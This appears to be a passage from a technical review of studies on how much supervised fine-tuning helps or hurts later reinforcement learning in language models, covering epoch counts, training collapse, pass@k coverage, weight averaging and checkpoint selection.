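Kang and colleagues compared different numbers of fine-tuning epochs on much larger test sets. They fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on mathematical reasoning, then ran GRPO with 16 answers per problem, and measured pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics tests with 64 samples per problem. They plot these results without giving exact values.

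Mistral's score after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs on the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. Kang and colleagues also report that eight epochs of SFT, which took four times the compute of two, gave a better model before reinforcement learning but a visibly worse one afterward. With Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning, but the score afterward got worse as SFT went on. For that model and dataset, running reinforcement learning directly on the base model would have been better.

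In one comparison on MATH-500 using a third model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model fine-tuned on varied, unrepeated data scored 5 percent lower than the one fine-tuned on repeated data before reinforcement learning and 5.94 percent higher afterwards (apparently percentage points). These runs differed in the number of distinct examples and sometimes in the learning rate, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of epochs.

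The choice of examples could matter as much as the depth of fine-tuning. Most of the SFT datasets that Kang and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B lowered its final score, but the longest worked solutions and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short ones both raised it. A study that varies only the number of epochs on one dataset could therefore be misleading about SFT in general.

For each SFT setting, Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times, tested at least four checkpoints from each run and reported the best score. This reduces the chance that one unlucky run will distort a comparison. It also hides instability, since a starting checkpoint could still look good if training from it collapsed in three runs out of four. Their results show the best score a developer might reach in several attempts, whereas Aphale and Liu average over seeds.

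### Learning to use a tool

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* gives the clearest case of reinforcement learning failing after either too little or too much fine-tuning. The paper started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was already strong at mathematics but almost never ran code, even when it had access to a Python interpreter. It fine-tuned the model on a larger model's solutions, which mixed written reasoning with short pieces of code, and tracked performance on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems.

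They describe three stages, which they call form, substance and noise. In the first stage, the model learned to call the interpreter often but not usefully. It repeated checks or got stuck in loops, more of its answers hit the length limit, and accuracy fell below that of the original model. In the second, the number of calls stabilised, the code began to help, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. In the third, the model increasingly copied incidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length, and performance levelled off or declined.

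The researchers then ran reinforcement learning from one checkpoint in each stage, after epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training collapsed when it started from the epoch-1 and epoch-16 checkpoints, but not from the epoch-8 one. The epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 one, so choosing by pass@1 would have meant starting from a checkpoint that led to collapse.

They attribute the failure at epoch 1 to the model calling the interpreter frequently before it had learned to do so productively. A reward based only on the final answer then reinforced some of its bad habits along with its successes.

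For epoch 16, they point to a numerical problem. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers quickly, and a second recomputes each token's probability to update the weights. The two probabilities should match but differ slightly in practice. If the first program gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the second gives it 0.002, the model is learning from an answer that is much less likely under the second program. The mismatch was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the teacher. They add that the interpreter's output, which the model did not write, makes the model more likely to produce tokens of extremely low probability, which make training harder.

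Lost diversity may still have contributed, because overfitting can reduce both diversity and stability. But other experiments in the same work support the emphasis on stability. Training collapsed with four weight updates per batch of answers, but not with one. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and stability improved further when the training program reused the generating program's choice of experts for each token. It is unknown whether these safeguards could have rescued the epoch-16 checkpoint, or whether repeated runs would have shown the same pattern.

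A mismatch of this kind might also have contributed to the collapse of the deepest Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint, where silent groups cannot explain the initial fall. Aphale and Liu report no measurements of such a mismatch.

The right number of fine-tuning epochs varied even within this project. The researchers used 8 for the 30-billion-parameter model, 12 for a 4-billion-parameter one, and 4 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools. Reinforcement learning improved the 4-billion-parameter model after 12 epochs of fine-tuning, so a limit of two or three epochs would have been wrong for this task.

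### Vulnerability detection and screen navigation

Two smaller studies make the comparison outside mathematics and ordinary programming. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. The model had to identify the flaw in one version of a function and recognise that it was gone in the repaired version. They fine-tuned for up to five epochs and found that too much SFT limited the gains from GRPO. They attribute this to the model exploring fewer alternatives.

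More SFT helped when it was followed by preference tuning instead of GRPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs sampled from the SFT model. Starting DPO from five epochs of SFT instead of one raised the share of correctly judged pairs of functions by 34.9 percent in relative terms. A second method, which uses pairs written by a stronger model, gained 14.5 percent. So longer SFT had not made the model untrainable in general. Unlike these methods, GRPO needs the model to keep producing useful new answers throughout training, so the contrast fits an explanation based on exploration. It does not prove that explanation, because the two kinds of training also differ in their loss functions and amount of compute.

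*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) built simulated apps and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to click from one screen to another. It fine-tuned the model for one to five epochs, then used reinforcement learning to reward individual clicks. The model with one epoch of SFT started with the lowest reward but learned fastest and ended with the highest.

A shorter comparison could have reversed the ranking of these checkpoints. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of SFT is best, but they tried nothing below one epoch, so the experiment doesn't establish a lower limit. For this comparison they report only the reward during training, which depended partly on using the right output format. That reward doesn't show whether the model with one epoch of SFT was also the best at navigating unfamiliar screens.

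### A deeply fitted model that stayed trainable

The strongest evidence against a general rule that deep SFT harms reinforcement learning comes from Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They wrote biographies of fictional people so that no model could have met the facts in pretraining. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two separate skills, answering questions from memorised facts and from facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning used questions that required both skills. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of an editor's business partner, with the editor's name in the prompt and the partner's details only in the model's memory.

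They ran GRPO from four SFT checkpoints:

| SFT steps | Training loss | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same as at 3,000 |

At a loss of 0.0004, the model had nearly memorised the training examples. Its average token entropy had fallen from 0.129 at step 3,000 to 0.071. Cheng and colleagues found no decline in reinforcement learning results, and they conclude that a confident SFT model can still be trained further.

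Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of SFT, the model's accuracy on the combined questions improved only moderately, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning rose sharply. The extra SFT helped more than the model's score before reinforcement learning suggested. If signs of overconfidence had appeared before step 2,000, stopping at the first one would have been a mistake.

Several features of the experiment may have protected the deep checkpoint. SFT and reinforcement learning used different kinds of questions, so the model had not memorised answers to the reinforcement learning questions. During SFT, the model also had to learn thousands of arbitrary facts, which requires a low loss. Each question had one correct answer and a short chain of steps, whereas a mathematics problem often has several different solutions, and training can make the model lose some of them. The experiment also may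 not have included checkpoints deep enough to show a decline.

The SFT data made a large difference in this setting. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models directly on the combined questions and then ran the same kind of reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on questions whose pattern of relations appeared in training and on questions with relations absent from the training questions.

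| Model and SFT data | Familiar patterns, before and after RL | New relations, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, separate skills | 26.8 → 82.0 | 22.4 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, combined questions | 71.9 → 79.3 | 26.1 → 33.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, separate skills | 14.9 → 74.9 | 20.8 → 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, combined questions | 51.3 → 83.8 | 10.5 → 17.1 |

For Qwen, SFT on the combined questions gave a much higher starting score on familiar patterns but left less room for reinforcement learning to improve it. The final score on new relations was far lower, which three repeated runs confirmed, averaging 31.5 percent compared with 48.8 percent for the other starting model. For Llama, however, reinforcement learning still added more than 32 points on familiar patterns after the same SFT, so direct training on the target task does not always use up the available improvement.

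Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@k for up to 512 samples per question. After SFT on the separate skills, the model trained with reinforcement learning still had a much higher pass@k than its SFT starting point at k = 512. After SFT on the combined questions, the two had almost the same pass@k by k = 32. The first result is evidence against treating pass@k after SFT as a strict limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, though it comes from small models on an artificial task designed to require a new combination of skills.

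### When too little fine-tuning is the problem

SFT can also be too short, as in the tool-use experiment, where starting from epoch 1 failed, and the biography experiment, where starting from step 1,000 gave a poor result. Kang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in mathematics. With SFT compute held fixed, they compared one epoch on a set of distinct examples with two epochs on half as many. In most experiments, the single epoch gave lower scores both before and after reinforcement learning, so some repetition helped more than additional examples.

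A small amount of SFT can be worse than none. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo on the shortest solutions in their dataset, its score first fell below the original model's and rose only as they added more examples. The score after reinforcement learning also fell and then rose, but it needed more examples to recover. A checkpoint taken when the SFT score had just returned to its original level would still have led to a worse final model than no SFT.

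These results suggest that the minimum useful amount of SFT depends on how much new behaviour the model has to learn. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to change how it reasoned to use an interpreter, and eight epochs worked well. Qwen3-4B-base could already solve mathematics problems in a form that reinforcement learning could improve, and most SFT lowered its final score. The studies used different data and training methods, so comparing them can guide a developer's first guess but cannot determine the right number of epochs.

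### Depth changes more than diversity

These experiments, like the pass@k curves, cannot fully separate the effects of format, distance from the base model and diversity, because all three change together as SFT goes on. Aphale and Liu reduced the difference in format by teaching every model the same one in a 100-step warm-up, but they could not vary the diversity of the answers while holding the distance between the weights constant.

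How far the weights move during fine-tuning could itself matter. Neural networks trained for a long time sometimes become slower to learn from new signals, which is called loss of plasticity. Aphale and Liu consider low entropy consistent with this, and *GUI Exploration Lab* also describes models from early in SFT as more plastic. A heavily fine-tuned checkpoint might therefore respond badly to reinforcement learning even if its answers were still diverse. The biography experiment shows that a very low training loss does not always cause this problem, but it did not measure how far the weights had moved.

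Another limitation is that Aphale and Liu ran reinforcement learning from every checkpoint with the same 400 steps, learning rate and sampling temperature. Their deepest Qwen run had begun to recover when it ended, and a smaller learning rate might have prevented the collapse. A higher temperature might have produced more varied groups. Their comparison shows which checkpoint does best under one recipe, but not whether a deep checkpoint could do equally well with a recipe chosen for it.

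To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change a deep checkpoint's diversity or its distance from the earlier weights without repeating SFT. Label smoothing was one attempt, but it changed accuracy so much that the result is hard to interpret. Averaging a deep checkpoint with an earlier one is more promising because it moves the weights back by a known amount, and the same reinforcement learning can start from both the original and the averaged model. Liu and colleagues did this with their over-trained EvoLM-4B.

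## Reinforcement learning started from averaged weights

Two studies each applied the same reinforcement learning to averaged weights and to ordinary SFT checkpoints. In both, the averaged model ended up better than the heavily fine-tuned checkpoint used in the average. The studies differ on whether averaging also beats stopping SFT earlier. Both used small models trained mostly on mathematics, and neither reports repeated runs.

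### GRPO from three starting points

Dang and colleagues continued training Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K questions and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on MATH questions with GRPO. They compared three starting points for each model:

- the last SFT checkpoint, after ten epochs;
- the SFT checkpoint with the highest pass@4;
- an equal average of the last checkpoint and the one from the first epoch.

Reinforcement learning used another 30,000 questions from MetaMath. The averaged model reached the highest pass@1. The checkpoint with the highest pass@4 did worse than the averaged model but better than the last SFT checkpoint, which improved slowly. The paper therefore recommends running SFT for as long as pass@1 improves, then averaging the result with an early checkpoint before starting reinforcement learning.

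Choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@4 is a form of the second remedy, using coverage to decide when to stop SFT, so this experiment compares the two remedies directly. Averaging did better. But k = 4 is a weak test of coverage. Pass@32 might have peaked at a different checkpoint, and the experiment included only one early checkpoint.

They also say that the averaged model needed "less data", meaning that it reached a given pass@1 after generating fewer answers during reinforcement learning. This does not count the SFT data. The averaged model needed all ten epochs of SFT, while a developer who stopped at the peak of pass@4 would have saved most of that training.

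Part of the saving may come from the averaged model's head start. It had the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning, so it would reach any target sooner even if all three models learned at the same rate. Dang and colleagues report that training from the average was more stable than training from the last checkpoint, which a head start would not explain. But they show the results only as curves, without error bars or the number of seeds, and do not give the group size or learning rate for GRPO. It's therefore hard to tell how large the advantage was or whether a second run would reproduce it.

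They attribute the last checkpoint's slow progress to low coverage, which would leave many groups with no correct answer, but they do not count these groups. Alternatively, many groups may have had only correct answers, which would also provide no learning signal but would not indicate lost coverage. MetaMath rewords a limited set of training problems, so the model had probably spent ten epochs imitating solutions to many of the problems later used in reinforcement learning.

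The comparison also covers only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether the averaged model kept its high pass@k during reinforcement learning. In separate runs, the same team trained several unaveraged Qwen checkpoints on GSM8K with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k sometimes fell. The same could happen to a model that starts with higher pass@k.

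### Repairing a model after 32 epochs of SFT

Liu and colleagues give exact scores for a similar experiment. They compared the 2-epoch and 32-epoch checkpoints of EvoLM-4B with a repaired version of the 32-epoch one. The repair, called Rejuvenation, averages the 32-epoch weights equally with the base model's and then resets a small set of neurons to their base values.

Every starting model received the same GRPO training, with groups of eight answers and a weak KL penalty. The evaluation covered five mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests of other knowledge (GPQA, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro). All scores are pass@1 percentages.

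| Start of reinforcement learning | Average before | Mathematics after | Other tests after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base | not given | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 5.4 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| 32 epochs with DFT loss | 8.5 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |

DFT, an alternative SFT loss that weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, is meant to limit overconfidence but helped only slightly. Averaging with the base model recovered 2.1 points, and the reset added another 0.5.

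Averaging alone thus brought the 32-epoch model to the same level as the 2-epoch model, which had a sixteenth of the SFT and no averaging. This result gives a developer who can choose when to stop training no reason to train longer and then average. Averaging could still help someone who has only an over-trained model and its base.

Liu and colleagues argue that their method also saves developers from running reinforcement learning from several checkpoints, which can be necessary to find the best place to stop SFT. But to tune the method's own settings, they ran reinforcement learning for each of five mixing shares and four reset sizes, so their search took hardly less compute than testing a few checkpoints.

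The full repair's lead over the 2-epoch model, 17.5 against 17.0, is too small to rely on, because Liu and colleagues report one result for each start. If the average varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of one point, it would take 32 runs from each start for a true difference of half a point to be twice its standard error.

The lead also depends on how they average the scores. They average each group of tests separately and then average the two results, so the three multiple-choice tests count as much as the five mathematics tests. When all eight tests count equally, the repaired model scores 18.0, the 2-epoch model 17.8 and the model with averaging alone 17.6.

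On mathematics, the repaired model was slightly worse than the 2-epoch model. Its whole advantage comes from the multiple-choice tests, which Liu and colleagues present as evidence of better generalisation. It scored 12.9 percent on GPQA and 26.2 percent on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing would score about 25 percent, and 6.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10 percent. Scores this low mostly reflect how often a model gives an answer that the grading program can read, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model kept more general knowledge.

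### Why the over-trained model learned less

During reinforcement learning, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity and suggest that over-training leaves the model in a sharp region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have large effects.

Large gradients do not by themselves produce large steps, because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size. If the gradients keep changing direction, they largely cancel in the average and the weights hardly move. This would fit a sharp region, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether the gradients changed direction more often.

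Reinforcement learning moved the weights much less than SFT had, so it was unlikely to undo the drift from 32 epochs of SFT by itself.

A shortage of mixed groups does not readily explain these results. On GSM8K, the 32-epoch model started at 31.7 percent accuracy and the repaired model at 18.5 percent. If every problem were equally hard, about 5 percent of the 32-epoch model's groups of eight would contain no correct answer, compared with 19 percent of the repaired model's. The repaired model would then have started with less signal, yet it improved more. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the repaired model might still have had better coverage, but Liu and colleagues do not report its pass@k.

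### How much to average and reset

In their notation, α is the over-trained weights' share of the mixture, or 1 − δ. They varied α without the reset and ran reinforcement learning from each mixture. The last row shows the unrepaired model.

| α | Mathematics | Other tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| 0.45 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.50 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 0.55 | 20.1 | 13.0 | 16.6 |
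| 0.60 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| 1.00 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |

All five mixtures in the table beat the unrepaired model on average, so the benefit of averaging is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Mixtures with more of the over-trained weights generally did better on mathematics, the subject of both SFT and reinforcement learning, and worse on the other tests. A developer interested only in mathematics would choose 0.55, which did about as well as stopping after two epochs.

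The exact best value of α is uncertain. The GPQA score fell from 14.7 to 9.3 percent between α = 0.50 and 0.55, a large drop for such a small change in the weights, while the score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.3 to 9.5 percent and then fell to 6.8 at 0.60. α was also chosen on the same tests used for the final results.

The sweep stops at α = 0.40, and the comparison has no run from the base model itself (α = 0). Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-4B-base gave a better result than most SFT, so without that run the experiment does not show how much of the SFT was worth keeping.

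The reset is meant to correct overconfidence that averaging leaves behind. It works in three steps:

1. Run the base and over-trained models on the same example answers and find the tokens where their entropies differ most.
2. Estimate how much each neuron in the over-trained model raises the score of the chosen token at those positions.
3. Take the top contributors for each token, combine the lists, and copy the base model's values for those neurons into the averaged model.

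The selected tokens were mostly logical connectives, not facts or calculations. Liu and colleagues argue that these tokens determine how the reasoning continues, so restoring entropy there should help the model explore.

The results are mixed. Without a reset, the average score after reinforcement learning was 17.0. Selecting the top 0.5 percent of neurons per token gave 16.7, 1 percent gave 17.5, 2 percent gave 17.3 and 4 percent gave 15.6. On mathematics alone, 0.5 percent scored best, at 20.3. The ablations do not include a reset of the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so they cannot show that targeting the overconfident ones matters.

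The whole repair had a similar effect on the 2-epoch model, which was not over-trained. The mathematics score fell from 20.0 to 18.9 after reinforcement learning, while the score on the other tests rose from 14.1 to 16.3. The overall average, 17.6, was almost the same as for the repaired 32-epoch model. So the repair undoes damage from over-training and also gives up some skill on the trained task for higher scores elsewhere.

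### Customer service with tools

Liu and colleagues also tested the full repair on Qwen3-8B with τ-bench. In this benchmark, a model handles customer requests by calling software tools while another model plays the customer. They used only Retail tasks for SFT and reinforcement learning, then tested on Retail and Airline tasks. The last column averages the same three multiple-choice tests as before. All scores were measured after reinforcement learning.

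| Start | Retail | Airline | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 78.3 | 16.1 | 60.3 |
| 32 epochs | 70.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 |
| 32 epochs, repaired | 77.0 | 17.5 | 60.5 |
| 32 epochs with DFT loss | 75.3 | 12.2 | 59.3 |

On Retail, the repair recovered 6.7 of the 8 points lost to the longer SFT. According to the text, the repaired model matched or exceeded the 2-epoch model on both kinds of task, but its Retail score is 1.3 points lower. On Airline, the unrepaired 32-epoch model scored highest, so the repair lowered its score.

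Unlike EvoLM-4B, Qwen3-8B scores well above chance on the multiple-choice tests, so its scores are a better measure of general knowledge. They hardly differ between starting weights, so the results from the larger model give little support to the claim that the repair improves generalisation.

### Why one average raised accuracy and the other lowered it

Before reinforcement learning, averaging weights raised pass@1 in Dang and colleagues' experiments, but the repair nearly halved it in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The difference could come from the anchor, the amount of over-training or the neuron reset.

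The anchor seems the most likely cause, since averaging with the base model, as Liu and colleagues did, also shrinks the effect of the early training that taught the answer format. The drops in accuracy suggest that the repaired model lost part of that format. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 13.7 to 2.6 percent, far below chance, but barely changed on the hard problems of OlympiadBench, from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, its ARC-Challenge accuracy rose to 26.2 percent, more likely because it learned to finish with a readable answer than because it learned that much science.

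Over-training could also contribute. EvoLM-4B processed 3.2 million examples over 32 epochs, about eleven times as many as Dang and colleagues' models processed over ten epochs. If this moved the weights further, the midpoint between the two models would be less likely to work well.

The reset also cannot be ruled out as a cause of the loss, because Liu and colleagues give no score for the averaged model before the reset and reinforcement learning. They say that averaging preserved much of the mathematics ability gained in SFT. If so, the reset would account for part of the loss.

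Averaging the 2-epoch and 32-epoch checkpoints, both of which Liu and colleagues had, would take little compute and could separate the first two explanations. If accuracy did not fall, the base anchor would be the main cause of the loss, but if it did, over-training would be the better explanation.

The repaired model started reinforcement learning with a low score but finished with the highest average. It gained 12.1 points, compared with 7.9 for the 2-epoch model and 4.9 for the unrepaired one. A developer who rejected averaged models for their low starting scores would have discarded this model.

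### Averages in longer training pipelines

Some developers start reinforcement learning from averaged weights, but their reports don't isolate the effect of averaging. *Limite 1B* describes a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model whose training includes several weight averages. Its developers first trained it on a stronger model's token probabilities and averaged the last five checkpoints. They then used preference tuning and two reinforcement learning runs.

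When the second run stopped making progress, they added a short stage of SFT on the model's weakest topics and averaged the result with the weights from before that stage. They then repeated the process and started a third reinforcement learning run from the second average. Contrary to the usual concern about SFT, they expected these short stages to raise pass@k by adding new abilities, but also to disturb the way of answering that reinforcement learning had taught. They meant averaging to preserve both the new abilities and that way of answering.

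With the same limit on answer length, accuracy on AIME 2026 was 87.0 percent before the two SFT stages, 91.4 percent after them and 94.0 percent after the third reinforcement learning run. On BeyondAIME it rose from 65.3 to 72.4 and then 74.3 percent. But the SFT stages also added new data and longer solutions, and the third run, unlike the earlier ones, used a learned value model to judge partial answers. No run started from the unaveraged weights. The final evaluation drew 32 answers per problem, enough to compute pass@32, but the report gives only pass@1.

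In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) roughly compare single models with a soup. They gave four AI agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a general assistant. Three of the agents' GRPO models contributed to the final result. The scores are averages over six tasks, including mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Agent | Starting weights for GRPO | Score of the agent's first SFT model | Score after GRPO | GPU hours for GRPO |
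|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One SFT model | 46.8 | 59.6 | 151 |
| 3 | One SFT model | 49.7 | 59.6 | 86.5 |
| 4 | Average of two SFT models | 48.0 | 61.7 | 68.5 |

The averaged start gave the best result with the least reinforcement learning. However, the agents chose their own data and settings, and Agent 4 benefited from a fix that Agent 3 had discovered. SFT had left Agent 3's model prone to endless repetition when it always chose the most likely token. The fix was to generate a quarter of the training answers this way, so that GRPO could penalise the loops. Agent 4 used it throughout, whereas the other two adopted it only after their first round. Each score also comes from a single evaluation, and Zhou and colleagues do not report pass@k for these models.

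Later in the project, the agents moved away from the base model instead of towards it. They averaged several models already trained with GRPO, then multiplied the average's total change from the base model by 1.2. The score rose from 63.3 to 64.0. This may be because averaging partly different updates makes the combined update shorter, and scaling it up restores some of the lost length. The result suggests that moving towards the base model helps only when training has gone too far from it, although the experiment did not test starting weights for reinforcement learning.

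### A comparison still to be made

None of these studies compares a soup of several SFT runs, an average of two checkpoints from one run, and a checkpoint chosen by coverage under the same reinforcement learning budget. Dang and colleagues tested the two-checkpoint average and the checkpoint chosen by coverage, but reported no repeat runs. Zhou and colleagues' agents tested something close to a soup of several runs, but without controls.

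The two kinds of average could behave quite differently. Suppose that several SFT runs start from the same base weights and that run i ends at

w_i = w_base + c + d_i,

where c is the change common to all the runs and d_i is particular to one. A soup keeps c in full. If the d_i are equally long and point in unrelated directions, averaging n runs divides the length of that part by √n. So if long SFT makes every run overconfident in the same way, a soup will keep the overconfidence. It could restore coverage if the runs had settled on different answers. Averaging an early and a late checkpoint shrinks everything learned between them, whether or not another run would have learned it too.

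A fair comparison would count all the compute each method uses. A soup of four runs takes four times the SFT compute of one run. Averaging two saved checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, but choosing a checkpoint by coverage requires sampling. Measuring pass@64 on 500 problems takes 32,000 answers per checkpoint, about the number in eight batches of the reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues used for EvoLM-4B.

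The experiment would need to run several seeds from each starting checkpoint and measure pass@1 and pass@k at large k before and after reinforcement learning. It should also count all-wrong and all-right groups separately, to show whether better coverage makes a checkpoint more trainable.

Stability should be tested separately by starting reinforcement learning from an average of the epoch-8 and epoch-16 checkpoints in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. This would show whether averaging can also prevent the collapse that occurred when reinforcement learning started from epoch 16 alone.

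## Validation loss and coverage as rules for when to stop

A developer who does not average weights has to pick a single SFT checkpoint, and one who does still needs an anchor with good coverage. Developers usually choose by validation loss, but they can choose by pass@k instead. Theory and evidence from SFT alone show when the two rules lead to the same choice and what drawbacks each one has.

### A formal definition of coverage

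Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage by comparing a model with the source of its training answers. (This is a third Chen, unrelated to the Codex paper or the direct-answer experiments.) Suppose the source, such as a stronger model, writes answer y to problem x with probability p_source(y|x), and the trained model writes it with probability p_model(y|x). The coverage profile is

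Cov_N = Pr[ p_source(y|x) / p_model(y|x) ≥ N ],

where y is an answer drawn from the source. This is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value means better coverage. If the source writes an answer with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.001, the ratio is 200. The answer counts as missed at N = 64 but not at N = 256, since 256 attempts by the model produce it about as often as one attempt by the source.

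Validation loss depends on the same ratio. For whole answers, the expected loss equals a constant plus the average of log(p_source/p_model), which is the KL divergence between source and model. Cov_N is the share of answers for which that logarithm is at least log N. The loss is therefore an average, and coverage describes the tail. A low average limits the tail:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N).

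With a KL divergence of 1 nat and N = 64, at most 32 percent of answers can be missed. But the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 25 nats, and the bound is useless unless N exceeds about 200 billion.

### Why coverage generalises faster than the loss

A model can cover the source well even when its loss is very high. Suppose the source gives one answer 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent, and the training set has 100 examples. The rarer answer is absent from the training set with probability 0.37. In that case, the model that best fits the training set gives that answer probability 0, so the KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.01 for every N.

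Chen, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for the model that assigns the highest total probability to its training set. This model's total log-probability on the training set is at least as high as the source's. If it missed a large share of the source's answers, it would also miss a similar share of the training examples, and its log-probability on each of those would be at least log N below the source's. It could make up for this only by exceeding the source's log-probability on the other examples, where the possible gain is limited, so it cannot miss many of the source's answers.

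Suppose the gains amount to at most 0.2 nats per training example. Each miss at N = 64 costs at least 4.16 nats, so the model can miss at most 4.8 percent of the examples. A larger N makes each miss more expensive and the limit tighter. The theorem has the form

Cov_N ≲ C_fine / log N + C_coarse,

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Both terms shrink as the number of training examples grows, and both rise with the number of meaningfully different models that training could produce. C_coarse counts two models as different only if their log-probabilities differ by an amount comparable to log N. The corresponding guarantee for KL divergence has an extra factor that can grow with the length of the answers. Coverage escapes this factor because a miss counts once, whether the model makes the answer a hundred times too rare or impossible.

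An experiment with small transformers fits this result. The models learned to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and a small part of the data was too hard for them to learn. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but Cov_N did not depend on path length.

### A lower loss with worse coverage

Suppose 90 percent of problems require method A and 10 percent require method B. The model cannot distinguish the two types, so it uses A with the same probability on every problem.

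| Probability of using A | Loss | Cov_8 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.957 |

The loss is lowest at 0.9, where the model is a tenth as likely as the source to use B on the problems that need it. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the loss and pass@1 but lowers pass@8. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the model can represent the source exactly.

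The main experiment in *The Coverage Principle* has the same structure. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training answer was always one of them. In 90 percent of the graphs, a rule based on odd and even node numbers determined which path was the answer, and in the other 10 percent the opposite rule did. Each graph contained enough information to identify which rule applied, but identifying it was too difficult for the model to learn. The researchers first trained the model on a broader mixture, then fine-tuned it for 50,000 steps with new graphs in every batch.

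KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, so a developer choosing a checkpoint by validation loss would have kept the final one. Cov_N fell and then rose as the model's coverage of the rarer type declined. The decline was not overfitting, since no graph was repeated in training and the model's fit to the source kept improving. KL divergence and Cov_N predicted pass@N about equally well at small N, but Cov_N predicted it better at large N.

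### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can compute Cov_N for most SFT data, because the source's probabilities are unknown. The paper therefore proposes comparing the checkpoints with one another on held-out example answers:

1. Compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each complete answer.
2. For every pair, find the share of answers to which the rival gives at least N times the candidate's probability.
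3. Record each candidate's largest share against any rival.
4. Keep the candidate for which this number is smallest.

In the two-method example with N = 4, the model that uses A half the time is never beaten by a factor of 4. The model that uses A 90 percent of the time loses because it is beaten by a factor of 5 on the rarer problems, which makes its worst share 10 percent. At N = 8 the two would tie, since neither is beaten by a factor of 8.

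The method requires no sampling or answer checking, so it takes about as much compute as measuring validation loss. In the graph experiment, it selected checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. But its theoretical guarantee is loose. For N = 64, one version bounds the selected checkpoint's Cov_512 by a constant times the sum of the best candidate's Cov_8, 1/8 and a small sampling error. A more elaborate tournament, which also samples answers from the checkpoints, removes the 1/8 term but requires a stronger assumption about the best candidate.

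Long solutions pose a more practical problem. If the losses of two checkpoints differ by 0.01 nats per token on a 1,000-token solution, one checkpoint gives the solution about 22,000 times the probability that the other does. Such a difference could come entirely from wording. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of final answers instead, which can only lower the measured share of misses. But the probability of a final answer is a sum over every solution that leads to it, and estimating that sum normally requires sampling. Nobody appears to have tested the tournament on mathematics or code, so it isn't yet a proven replacement for pass@k.

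### From one pass to repeated epochs

The paper is mainly about pretraining, although it divides the data into prompts and answers, which is closer to SFT. Its central theorem applies to the best-fitting model regardless of how many passes over the data training takes to reach it, so repeated epochs do not contradict the theorem. Judging by the stated batch size and number of steps, the models in the path-length experiment trained for ten epochs on 512,000 examples.

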